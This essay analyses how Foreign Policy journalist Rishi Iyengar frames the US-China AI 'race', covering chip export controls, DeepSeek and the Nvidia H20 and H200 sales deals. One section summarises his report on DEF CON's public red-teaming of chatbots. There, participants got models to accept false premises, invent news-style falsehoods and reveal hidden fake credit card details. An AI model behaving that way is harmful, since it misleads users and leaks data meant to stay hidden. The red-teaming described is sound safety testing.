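# How Rishi Iyengar frames the US-China "AI race" and its critics

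## Who Rishi Iyengar is and how to read a reporter's framing

Rishi Iyengar is a journalist at *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine on international affairs. He covers the intersection of technology and geopolitics, including, since at least 2022, the US-China rivalry over artificial intelligence, which politicians, executives and much of the press call a "race".

Iyengar grew up in Pune, India, and holds a political science degree from the city's Fergusson College and a master's in journalism from Columbia University. He reported for *Time* from Hong Kong for two years. His subjects ranged from Afghan cricket to the drug war in the Philippines, according to CNN Business' *Rishi Iyengar*. He then spent six years at CNN Business, first as India editor in New Delhi and then as a technology writer in San Francisco, according to his author page, Foreign Policy's *Rishi Iyengar*. His current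 title is slightly unclear. Concordia's undated profile, *Rishi Iyengar*, has "Senior Correspondent" in the heading and "staff writer" in the text. On Bluesky, Iyengar (2025) calls himself a staff writer covering "(mostly) technology". He announced there on 17 April 2025 that he was now the official co-author, with John Haltiwanger, of Situation Report, Foreign Policy's weekly national-security newsletter.

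Iyengar's author page in mid-2024 carried pictures from fifteen articles, and only three plainly belonged to stories about chips or AI: a chip factory, a forum on AI security at the US Capitol, and a hacking conference where people probed AI systems for flaws. The others included Zelensky, Modi, Biden with Xi, and missiles on a Tehran billboard. He comes to AI from covering international politics, so I would guess that he quotes officials and executives more often than machine-learning researchers.

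### Why chips can be a chokepoint

Much of the US-China story is about compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around ten percent. Chips are physical objects that have to cross borders, so a government can stop shipments. The supply chain for AI chips also has several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that a government can cut others off there.

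The American company Nvidia designs the H200, a powerful AI chip released in 2024, but does not make it, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chip designers use specialised software from a handful of firms. The finished design goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories, called fabs, coat a thin wafer of silicon, expose it to ultraviolet light to transfer a pattern, and etch the pattern to form billions of tiny switches. This can take two months and thousands of steps, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal survey for the American Society of International Law.

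The exposure step is lithography. For the most advanced chips, it needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML in the Netherlands builds them. A fab costs billions of dollars, and a single machine inside it can cost more than a hundred million.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a policy podcast, lists this memory with AI chips and chipmaking equipment among the things Washington might let China buy.

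The legal survey cites Iyengar's 28 October 2022 article, "Biden Short-Circuits China", in a footnote to support the point that these stages may all take place in different countries.

Regan (2026), in *Chips and Chokepoints*, reports a lecture in which Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, stressed "supply elasticity": reliance on a foreign supplier matters less if other sources exist or if production can grow quickly. Advanced chips are a chokepoint because they meet neither condition. Miller added that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip alone. The United States depends on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links, so it is vulnerable too.

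### How a US licence reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. In 2022 the United States made 12 percent of the world's semiconductors and none of the most advanced ones, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would have missed most of the chips that mattered.

The foreign direct product rule gets round this by basing jurisdiction on how a product is made. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, describes the Biden administration's test for AI chips. A chip falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if American-made equipment played any part in producing it. Every fab in the world uses at least some American equipment, so every chip of the listed kind needs a US licence before anyone can supply it to a Chinese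 buyer.

Suppose a British start-up designs a chip powerful enough to fall under the controls, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a distributor in Singapore sells it to a data centre in Shenzhen. The seller needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, because TSMC uses American tools in its factory, even though no American company took part in the deal. Under a separate provision, American companies and individuals need a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China, and servicing a machine counts as support.

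The rule's weak spot is its dependence on American content. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could in principle build equipment without any US technology and sell it to China, and the rule would not apply to them, so the legal survey treats the cooperation of those two governments as critical. The US government can also choose to grant licences. President Trump allowed sales of two Nvidia chips, the weaker H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue and later the H200 for 25 percent, as Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts. The controls also have to be enforced. When the Commerce Department introduced a new rule to close gaps that China had exploited, Council on Foreign Relations' *The Spillover* noted in November 2026 that questions about enforcement remained. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December 2026, describes a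 policy still balanced between making deals with Beijing and enforcing the controls strictly.

Miller and Mueller disagree about whether the controls serve their purpose. Miller suggested that without them China might already be a global leader in AI. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that they push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so build the rival that Washington fears. Nobody can directly test Miller's claim about what would have happened without the controls. Mueller has some visible evidence, since Beijing now discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, but a government that wanted its own chip industry might do that even without controls. A journalist who writes that chips give Washington leverage over China is therefore taking a side in this dispute, unless they attribute the belief to officials.

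### Three claims inside one word

Race framing means presenting US-China AI development as a contest that one side wins and the other loses. It often merges the claims that the two countries compete, that the competition has a finish line, and that the loser suffers lasting harm.

Hardly anyone denies that the US and China are competing over AI. The claim that their race has a finish line needs much more support, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes where Washington found it. After the release of ChatGPT, three ideas became popular in US policy circles: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could outthink the smartest humans, was close; it would arrive suddenly; and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The idea of a finish line depends heavily on AGI arriving suddenly. If progress is gradual, a country six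 months behind reaches each point six months late, which is a disadvantage but leaves no obvious moment when anybody has won. If a system leaps ahead in weeks, a six-month lead could decide the contest.

People who take the rivalry seriously still reject the idea that it has a finish line. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the two countries, including races to bring AI into national-security organisations, to spread it through the economy and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. China may also be less focused on AGI than the race framing implies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese developers focus more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, partly because they lack chips and capital and partly because Beijing wants them to. Even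 Miller, who defends export controls, named no finish line when an interviewer asked what a decisive American "win" would look like. He listed advantages that a country can hold for a while and then lose: fast deployment, productivity growth, US firms at the forefront and quicker military adoption, all while keeping the world stable.

The plainest version of the lasting-harm claim appears in a George Washington University account of a strategy report on China. Explaining the report, Bajraktari called the contest zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and said, "Whoever ends up being the first will set the rules of the road." The claim could hold even if the race has no finish line, since a country that trails for twenty years may still lose markets and influence. But it requires a reason to think the lag would be permanent, and setting the rules first is a reason only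 if later arrivals cannot rewrite them.

The US government used the word "race" in the title of its July 2025 policy, "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan". Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objects that the idea of a race comes from Western winner-takes-all capitalism and poorly suits a technology that needs cooperation. The point about origins is the weaker part of that objection, because an idea can be Western and still describe the world correctly, and Bajraktari thinks Beijing also sees the contest as zero-sum. In Project Syndicate's *AI’s Shadow Global Governance* (2026), J.P. Singh objects instead that most coverage portrays two dominant players and every other country at risk of falling behind, when the reality is far more complex.

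Race framing means describing events as a race, while racing dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to cut safety work for fear of falling behind. That pressure can be real even if there is no finish line, as long as the competitors believe there is one.

### Questions to put to each article

A columnist argues for a framing openly. A reporter mostly conveys one through selection, and five questions help to bring the selection into view.

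1. Whom does he quote, and in what order?
2. Which claims does he make in his own voice?
3. Does he attribute the word "race" to someone, or assert it himself?
4. What does he present as being at stake?
5. Does he mention safety risks?

The order of quotes matters because the first person quoted tends to define the problem, and everyone quoted later is responding to that definition. It also matters who is speaking, because a claim inside quotation marks belongs to the speaker. Iyengar's posts include both other people's words and his own opinions. In October 2025 he posted, without comment, the closing line of a speech by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which thanked the audience for "Making America Great Again". The post doesn't show what Iyengar thinks of Nvidia. Seven months earlier he had given his own opinion of an announcement by the driverless-car company Waymo, linking to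 it and predicting, from his experience of traffic in Washington, that it was unlikely to end well.

Unstated claims are the hardest to catch. Mueller complained that reporters covering Huang's brief resignation in November 2026 asked how Nvidia had undermined export controls and took it for granted that the controls were wise. The question about stakes helps expose such assumptions. If an article presents America's lead as the only thing at risk, its readers have already accepted that the lead is what matters.

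A column by one of Iyengar's colleagues shows that the answers can differ within one article. Palmer (2025), in *China Brief*, opens with Senator Elissa Slotkin, who said that the United States was in "a tech race with China" and that AI was the most important part to win. Palmer then rejects the AI race's importance in his own voice, but he writes of "the U.S.-China technology race" as a plain fact and says clean energy and biotechnology are the parts that deserve more attention. Someone who only counted the word "race" would miss this distinction. On safety, Palmer mentions AI's cognitive and economic side effects but not the danger that rivals will cut corners.

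### One sentence by Iyengar

In May 2023 Iyengar published "The Global Race to Regulate AI". Foreign Policy's *Why It's So Hard to Regulate AI* (2023), a collection introduced by the editor Chloe Hadavas, quotes one sentence from it. He wrote that AI, "with its immense potential to transform economies and societies", though "not necessarily for the better", presents an unprecedented challenge.

Iyengar attributes the quoted words to no one, so the judgement is his own. He names no country or winner, and presents the stakes as the condition of economies and societies in general. He concedes in an aside that AI may leave them worse off but doesn't say how, so he could mean job losses or a catastrophe. He makes none of the three race claims, not even the one about competition.

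The headline does use the word "race", but for governments hurrying to write rules. That could become race framing if the article went on to argue that the first regulator binds everyone else, which would be close to Bajraktari's point about the rules of the road. The sentence is compatible with that argument but doesn't make it. Hadavas also chose the sentence to open a collection on regulation, and an editor introducing a collection on chips might have picked a different one.

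### What the evidence can bear

The evidence includes no complete article by Iyengar, only quoted sentences, headlines, summaries, other writers' citations and his own posts. These fragments can show that an article mentions something, such as safety risks, but not that the article omits it. They also can't show the order in which he quotes people.

Headlines are poor evidence about a reporter, since editors usually write them. "Biden Short-Circuits China" sounds combative, but the phrase may not be Iyengar's. He does write some of the display text in the newsletter Situation Report, including for items he didn't report. In October 2025 he said he was proud of a subheading he had come up with for Haltiwanger's item on nuclear testing. According to the summary of Foreign Policy's *China's AI Acceleration* (2026), which ran in the newsletter that August, Washington "isn't sure how to counter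 Chinese technological advancements". "Counter" suggests a contest, but Iyengar, Haltiwanger or an editor could have chosen the word.

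## His reporting from 2022 to 2024: chip controls and the contest to regulate AI

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced two rules that restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. Sellers now needed a licence to supply China with those chips, computers containing them, and much of the software and equipment used to make them. The department also tightened the rules on goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. In *A Seismic Shift*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the new controls the most expansive export-control action in decades.

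### The military justification and its critics

The Commerce Department's four-page summary described the aim of the export controls as making it harder for China to buy or produce certain advanced chips with "military applications", according to CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*. *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology* (Kannan and Rizvi, 2022) lists three uses that Washington wanted to prevent: weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and surveillance. A government can want to prevent any of these without seeing AI as a race.

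But the controls also covered buyers with no connection to the military. Carnegie Endowment (2022) explains part of the reasoning. Washington had long banned sales for military use, yet the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, kept buying advanced AI chips through intermediaries and shell companies. American firms had designed these chips, which were made in Taiwan and South Korea. A ban on military buyers doesn't work if sellers can't tell who the final buyer is, which is an argument for restricting all Chinese buyers. But then a games company in Shanghai loses its chips too, and to Beijing the policy looks like an attempt to hold back the whole economy.

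Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given Beijing some grounds for that reading. In a September 2022 speech, he said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. That goal is about relative position, so it is closer to race framing than the list of military uses is, although it has no end point.

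The Carnegie Endowment also reports that some analysts had already raised the objection Mueller makes now, that a broad ban would speed up China's own chip industry. Selling chips to China improves its capabilities but also keeps Chinese companies dependent on suppliers that Washington can cut off, and Washington loses that leverage once it cuts them off.

The critics had a strong case against the first version of the policy. In early September 2022, the public learned of restrictions that stopped Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, from selling their high-end AI chips to China. On their own, these would have removed the strongest foreign competitors from the Chinese market and left it to local designers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* treats the October rules as completing the policy. Those rules also restricted access to the design software, factories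 and chipmaking machines that Chinese designers need. This answers the critics for as long as China can't build the machines, but the longer-term worry remains because the same rules give Chinese firms a much stronger reason to try.

Specialists disagreed less about how big a step the rules were. The China Project's *New U.S. chip rules* quotes Jim Lewis of CSIS, who expected them to set China back years and compared them with Cold War rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the United States had "essentially declared war" on China's ability to advance its high-performance computing.

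### Iyengar on the chip controls

"Biden Short-Circuits China" appeared three weeks after the announcement. Iyengar probably wrote it, but this can't be confirmed from his mid-2024 author page, which lists only his recent work. The legal survey cites the article only on the geography of chipmaking, so the citation doesn't show how the article handled the military justification.

His next known article on the subject came a year later. On 17 October 2023 the Biden administration tightened the rules to close loopholes and catch up with newer technology, according to *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023), a magazine article that also presents AI as a source of commercial and, even more critically, military advantage. In *Biden Turns a Few More Screws on China's Chip Industry*, Iyengar (2023) quoted Emily Kilcrease, who directs a programme on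 economics and security at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. She played down the new rules, saying, "I don't think that they shift the landscape as significantly" as the previous year's. She called the 2022 rules a fundamental shift in policy and thought the administration had since backed off a little, at least in its rhetoric.

In her quoted remarks, Kilcrease questions only how much had changed, not the purpose of the controls or the idea of a race. Her remarks are also consistent with the other article's talk of escalation, since a small legal change can still anger Beijing.

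Iyengar addressed the cost to American companies in his own voice, writing that the chip firms likely to suffer most "don't appear to be pressing the panic button, at least publicly". A company with shareholders has good reasons to sound calm in public while it lobbies in private, so the absence of public alarm is weak evidence that the rules cost the industry little. The words "at least publicly" allow for this, but a hurried reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the companies didn't mind.

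### A race to write rules

Between the two rounds of chip controls, Iyengar wrote about a different contest in "The Global Race to Regulate AI" (May 2023). Foreign Policy introduced the article with a joke that the intelligence may be artificial, but the regulation is real, "or might be". The magazine doubted whether the governments' rules would ever arrive.

The order of the countries is also different in this contest, with China ahead in 2023 by Matt Sheehan's account. His essay, which the editor placed beside the article in a collection, credited China with some of the world's earliest and most sophisticated AI rules and asked what the United States could learn from them. Being first is also less clearly a win with rules than with chips. In the same collection, Bhaskar Chakravorti warned that AI rules designed to protect democracy in the United States could endanger it abroad.

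Iyengar returned to regulation in April 2024 with *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety*, a Foreign Policy article on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The previous August, he had been at the hacking conference DEF CON in Las Vegas among more than 2,000 people, most of whom tried to make chatbots misbehave. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied the models, and the White House backed the event. The article reports the results, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence analysed with researchers from Google and Cohere, two of the participating companies.

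Iyengar mainly argues that chatbots are easy to trick and that ordinary users can do it by accident. Models are designed to be helpful, so they tend to accept whatever a question assumes. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot explained that Qatar held the position because of its large reserves of high-quality ore. Iyengar adds that Qatar is not among the top producers. Another asked for fiction in the style of a news story and received an account of Ronald Reagan's life as a Soviet spy. Others got chatbots to give wrong answers to maths problems, invent places and reveal fake credit card details that the organisers had hidden in the system.

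Iyengar quotes only people who worked on the analysis, and only from their press release and report. He includes no company executive, government official or outside critic. The reservations come from Humane Intelligence itself, whose researchers called the work preliminary and said that public red teaming can't replace other measures. The exercise covered only text, for example, and not images, audio or video. Iyengar writes that harms were "in abundant evidence" but doesn't say how often the attacks succeeded, which an outsider might have asked.

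He also writes, without attribution, that the potential for AI models to spread misinformation and hate speech is "growing exponentially", though a single exercise can't show growth. He has better support for the narrower worry about elections. *Foreign Policy* attended a second exercise in January 2024, where journalists, experts and state election officials tested several models on the coming US presidential vote and found similar problems with accuracy.

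In this article, Iyengar writes that governments "have been scrambling to place guardrails around the technology". His examples are the European Union's AI Act, a United Nations resolution and a partnership between the United States and Britain. The full text leaves out China, including its AI rules, which Sheehan had described in the same magazine. The word "scrambling" suggests that governments are hurrying to keep up with the technology rather than to beat one another.

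Iyengar also doesn't discuss racing dynamics. Eight rival developers had put their models up for attack, but he doesn't ask whether competition leads them to release products before they are ready. His one relevant detail, that OpenAI had just delayed the public release of a voice-cloning tool for safety reasons, suggests the opposite. One delay doesn't show that companies can resist competitive pressure, but it would have been a natural place to raise the question.

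### Supply shocks and tech hawks

Several of Iyengar's other articles from spring 2024 can be identified by matching the photographs on his author page with those beside headlines in *China*, Foreign Policy's list of its China stories. The headlines and subheads are weak evidence of what he argued.

Two of the subheads concern the fragility of supply. "The Chipmaking World Hedges Its Taiwan Bets" appeared in April, the month of a major earthquake in Taiwan, and its subhead calls building chip factories off the island "a global imperative". The other subhead introduces an article on how riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, had disrupted the supply of nickel. Chipmaking is so concentrated that Washington can cut China off, but an earthquake could also cut off everyone, including the United States, so where chips are made matters regardless of who is ahead.

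An interview with Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign-policy chief, carried the headline "We Are Allied, but We Are Not Aligned". The interview covered the United States, China, Ukraine and Gaza, and nothing ties the phrase to chips. The headline therefore does not show that allies were reluctant to support chip controls, though such reluctance would be a serious problem because the controls rely on Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

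The article closest to the race debate was "The Tech Hawks Took Down TikTok. Now What?" Its photograph came from the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technology investors and politicians at the US Capitol. The Washington Times (2024) previewed the event, where officials from the defence-technology companies Palantir and Anduril were to meet members of Congress and people from the CIA. One panel was titled "America's Readiness for an AI Pearl Harbor". Jacob Helberg, an organiser, said Americans needed to recognise that their country was in an AI race with China and could no longer treat national security as an afterthought.

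According to the subhead of the *Foreign Policy* article, Silicon Valley and Washington were finding common ground on China, but "some worry about groupthink." These unnamed sceptics object to how people reached their conclusion. People who talked one another into the idea of a race could still be right about it, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

Responsible Statecraft, a publication sceptical of military intervention, lends the worry some support in its account of what appears to be the same forum. The organisers asked none of the journalists present to moderate, and politicians and very rich people held largely unstructured conversations in front of the audience. Senator Todd Young argued there that Americans would have to accept AI drones that make "life and death decisions", because their enemies would surely build them. This is a clear case of racing dynamics, because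 Young treats a prediction about a rival as a sufficient reason to give up a limit, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

### The Geneva talks

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks at Woodside, California, the previous November. *Foreign Policy* published "Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?" ten days after the Geneva meeting. Iyengar's author page links to the article with a photograph of the two leaders at Woodside, but the photograph is not evidence that he covered the summit.

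The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) appears to present the article's opening. It describes the Geneva meeting and the previous week's climate talks as rare amid an escalating diplomatic conflict. It adds that the two countries "seek to develop and dominate the technologies of the future", above all AI, and that each wants to impose its values on the rules.

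If the wording is Iyengar's, this is the closest he comes to framing AI as a race in his known work from these years. The verb "dominate" implies a loser, because two countries can't both dominate a technology. The sentence attributes the ambition to the governments and leaves open whether either could achieve it. But it credits no official or expert with the description, and it links the contest to build AI with the contest to regulate it.

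Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official who runs the Krach Institute, said that the real test was whether the United States could "innovate faster, smarter, and better in AI", so that it and its allies would set the norms. On this view, a country earns the right to write the rules by building the technology first, and talks are useful only if they serve that end. Giuda is sceptical of the talks but accepts the race. The institute's page features her because she is its chief executive, so it is a poor guide to how much weight the article gave her. The article also quoted Helen Toner, a strategist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former OpenAI board member, but CSET's notice of the article (2024) doesn't include her words.

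*Foreign Policy* reported "some progress" from the meetings in its subhead but added that competition over technology still dominated the relationship. The second claim has held up better. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the Geneva meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In 2024, Washington rejected trading chips for safety commitments, and Carnegie advises it to do the same in 2026.

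## His reporting in 2025 and 2026: DeepSeek, Nvidia sales and Chinese advances

In 2024 the US government refused to give China access to chips in exchange for safety commitments. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, then led many Americans to doubt that chips gave the United States much leverage. In August 2025 the government agreed to allow chip sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

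### What DeepSeek showed

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 system, for $5.6 million. The next month it released R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, and charged very little for it. American technology stocks plunged. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the drop to the apparent fall in costs and the low prices. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*, the company's developers said they had used far less computing power than their competitors and could rely more on less sophisticated chips. If so, cutting China off from the best chips might not achieve much.

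Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls may be speeding China up. Chinese engineers who can't get enough chips learn to use the ones they have more efficiently, while American companies lose sales. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* accepted that DeepSeek had made real technical breakthroughs but blamed part of its success on how Washington had carried out the earlier controls. It concluded that controls could still help the United States win the race, but only if Washington stopped large-scale chip smuggling and kept Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from producing a viable alternative to American AI chips.

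Chips still matter when training becomes more efficient. Suppose a new technique halves the compute needed to train a given model. A company with 10,000 chips can now do what used to take 20,000, but a rival with 100,000 chips can adopt the technique too and still has ten times as much compute. A country trying to stay ahead therefore keeps its advantage, but it becomes harder to stop a rival from reaching a fixed level, such as an AI system good enough for a particular weapon, because the rival needs half as many chips to get there. This made DeepSeek a bigger problem for the Commerce Department's original military justification than for Jake Sullivan's goal of keeping as large a lead as possible.

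Brookings is probably right that scarcity encouraged efficient engineering. But the controls sped China up overall only if the same engineers would have made less progress with more chips, and DeepSeek's success alone can't show that. Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, made the testable prediction that the controls would hurt DeepSeek more as it tried to scale up.

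In *Foreign Policy*'s review of AI and chips in 2025, Iyengar's colleague Amelia Lester wrote that experts were still debating how far R1 had been a "Sputnik moment", a rival's achievement that shocks a country as the Soviet satellite shocked the United States in 1957. She wrote that the model "raised questions" about whether Biden's controls worked, but she did not answer them.

In February 2025, two months before he officially became co-author of the newsletter Situation Report, Iyengar posted that he was going to his first Munich Security Conference to co-anchor the newsletter with another colleague. His known posts from that year begin on 4 February, about a week after the market fell, and none mentions DeepSeek, though his articles may.

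### The H20 and the 15 percent deal

According to Lester's review, alarm about DeepSeek at first led the Trump administration to tighten control of Nvidia's sales to China. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. On 15 July, after Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House, Nvidia announced that sales would resume. FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) called this a much-needed boost for China in the AI race and warned that the H20 would help China bring AI into its military quickly while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

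The administration did have a strategic argument for selling, which Rhodium Group describes as a move from a fixed limit to a "sliding scale". Under Biden, the limit on the chips China could buy stayed fixed while American chips improved, so the gap would grow over time. The Trump administration objected that Huawei would eventually make a chip as good as the limit allowed, and that the ban would then leave the Chinese market to Huawei without keeping such chips out of China. On a sliding scale, Washington would let Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improved, so that Chinese buyers had less reason to switch.

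This is a reasonable answer to the old worry that controls build up China's own industry, but it also means that every advance by Huawei gives China access to better American chips. Whether that is a good trade depends on how fast Huawei can improve without the income from its home market, though Chinese government subsidies can replace some of that income.

The August deal was harder to defend on these grounds. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licences. Trump said he first asked for 20 percent and Huang negotiated him down, according to Fortune (2025). Trump also called the H20 "obsolete", which, if true, would mean the April ban had little military purpose. The payment also did nothing to reduce any danger the chip did pose.

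Critics worried more about the precedent than about the H20 itself. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), the chips were unlikely to transform China's prospects in AI, but the administration could now use security arguments and export licences as leverage over private companies, which would damage Washington's credibility. Jennifer Lind, a specialist in international relations, told Fortune (2025) that the decision reflected "political whim and personalist politics" rather than careful calculation about Chinese military power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the precedent as an advantage and called the deal a model.

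Sullivan told The Wire China (2025) that advanced AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender, and that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". The magazine reported that the controls had become bargaining chips in trade talks with China. That makes it hard for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tell which American security claims are sincere.

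### Officials on trade, in Iyengar's posts

Iyengar also reported on the administration's trade policy during these months. In June 2025 he posted a remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the chip licences, that "Earlier countries get a better deal" on trade and tariffs. In October he quoted Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro as saying, "Foreigners are going to be paying to fix the vulnerabilities in our supply chain." Iyengar presented this as Navarro's rationale for Trump's trade and tariff policy and added no opinion.

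In his remark about tariffs, Navarro uses a security problem to justify collecting money. The chip deal also links security and money, but in that case an American company pays its own government for permission to sell something the government had called a security risk. Iyengar doesn't make this comparison in his posts.

He sometimes gives his own view of a policy. In May 2025 he wrote that Trump's crackdown on international students would disproportionately hurt India and cost the US economy $44 billion. Of 25 posts from February to November 2025, only the one quoting Huang's keynote speech concerns Nvidia, and none mentions export controls. In late October he said he'd had a "five-byline kind of week", so the posts cover only a small part of his work.

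### The H200 and the arguments for selling it

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The approval did not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips or the coming Rubin generation (Fortune, 2025). Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that Xi had "responded positively". The H200 was a major upgrade from the H20, which China had largely rejected (Axios, *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China*, 2025).

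This time the government wanted 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the proposal would send chips made in Taiwan to the United States for inspection and charge an import tax before they went on to China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that this would raise $6.5 billion, or about 0.13 percent of US tax revenue. That is a lot for one company's licence but too little to explain the policy on its own.

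ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supported the sales and opposed the fee. It argued that sales would take money from Chinese competitors, pay for research into the next generation of American chips and keep leading Chinese AI companies dependent on US technology, and that the fee would undermine all of this. The argument is consistent, since it makes no sense for Washington to make Nvidia's chips more expensive or less profitable if it wants Chinese companies to choose them over Huawei's.

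Nvidia argued that its absence from China was itself a national-security risk because it helped Chinese chipmakers catch up. The company also had a large commercial interest in this conclusion. Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion that year and hundreds of billions by the end of the decade. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but a reporter who quotes Huang on security should mention it.

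Opponents focused on what China could do with the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the sales risked "turbocharging" China's bid for technological and military dominance. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations pointed to research showing that China's military was seeking Nvidia chips. They also expected more bargaining, since Beijing might turn down the H200 and ask for Blackwell instead. But Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump could still keep America's edge in the AI race.

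Hardly anyone in this argument rejected the idea of a race. ITIF wanted to sell chips so that China would stay dependent, Warren wanted to withhold them so that it would stay weaker, and Phillips-Robins thought the lead could survive some sales. Axios wrote in its own voice that the two countries were "locked in an AI race". If Iyengar quotes Huang against export controls, that doesn't count as scepticism about the race, because Huang disagrees about how to win it, not about whether there is anything to win.

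Washington was still prosecuting people for unauthorised sales. The Atlantic Council noted that on the morning of Trump's announcement, the US attorney's office in Houston publicised the disruption of an operation to smuggle H200s and older H100s to China. The two actions are legally consistent, because a licensing system has to punish those who evade it, but they make it harder to argue that the H200 was too dangerous for any Chinese buyer.

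Reuters, cited by The National (2026), reported that by 14 May 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. Nvidia still wanted to be completely free of the export rules. Trump and Xi held a summit that month, but it is unclear how Iyengar covered it.

### "China's AI Acceleration"

The 7 August 2026 edition of Situation Report had "China's AI Acceleration" as its headline, but no byline confirms that Iyengar wrote the item.

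Foreign Policy's summary of the edition lists "A Chinese AI conundrum in Washington", followed by a possible reopening of the Strait of Hormuz and the cost of Trump's new battleships. The newsletter therefore presents AI as one national-security problem among several, as a national-security newsletter probably would whoever wrote the item. Readers who know the subject only from such a newsletter will mostly encounter Chinese AI as something for Washington to deal with.

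The wording still does not fully frame AI as a race. "Acceleration" means that China is moving faster, not that it is ahead or about to win. The summary describes Washington as unsure how to respond, which assumes a rivalry, but it mentions neither a finish line nor lasting harm to the loser. The word "conundrum" suggests that all the available policies have serious drawbacks. That was a fair description in August 2026, because the administration had tried a ban, a 15 percent deal and a 25 percent deal in little more than a year.

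The summary of PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (November 2026) calls China America's "rival in the race to dominate artificial intelligence" without attribution. It also says people are debating whether the United States is doing enough to keep advanced chips from China, which leaves out the question of whether it should. The *Foreign Policy* summary leaves that question more open, because a government that doesn't know how to respond might still decide to change its aims.

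### Renting chips abroad

By late 2026 Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips without bringing them into China, by renting computing time over the internet from data centres in Malaysia that had bought the chips. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) cites a November report in the *Wall Street Journal* that giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that this route was legal and that the US government had mostly chosen the system for good reasons.

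On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close the route with a rule that requires licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. Enforcement is still in doubt, partly because customers can use the chips remotely. A customs officer can find a crate of chips, but finding a Chinese customer who rents them requires knowing who is behind each account and what the computers are doing.

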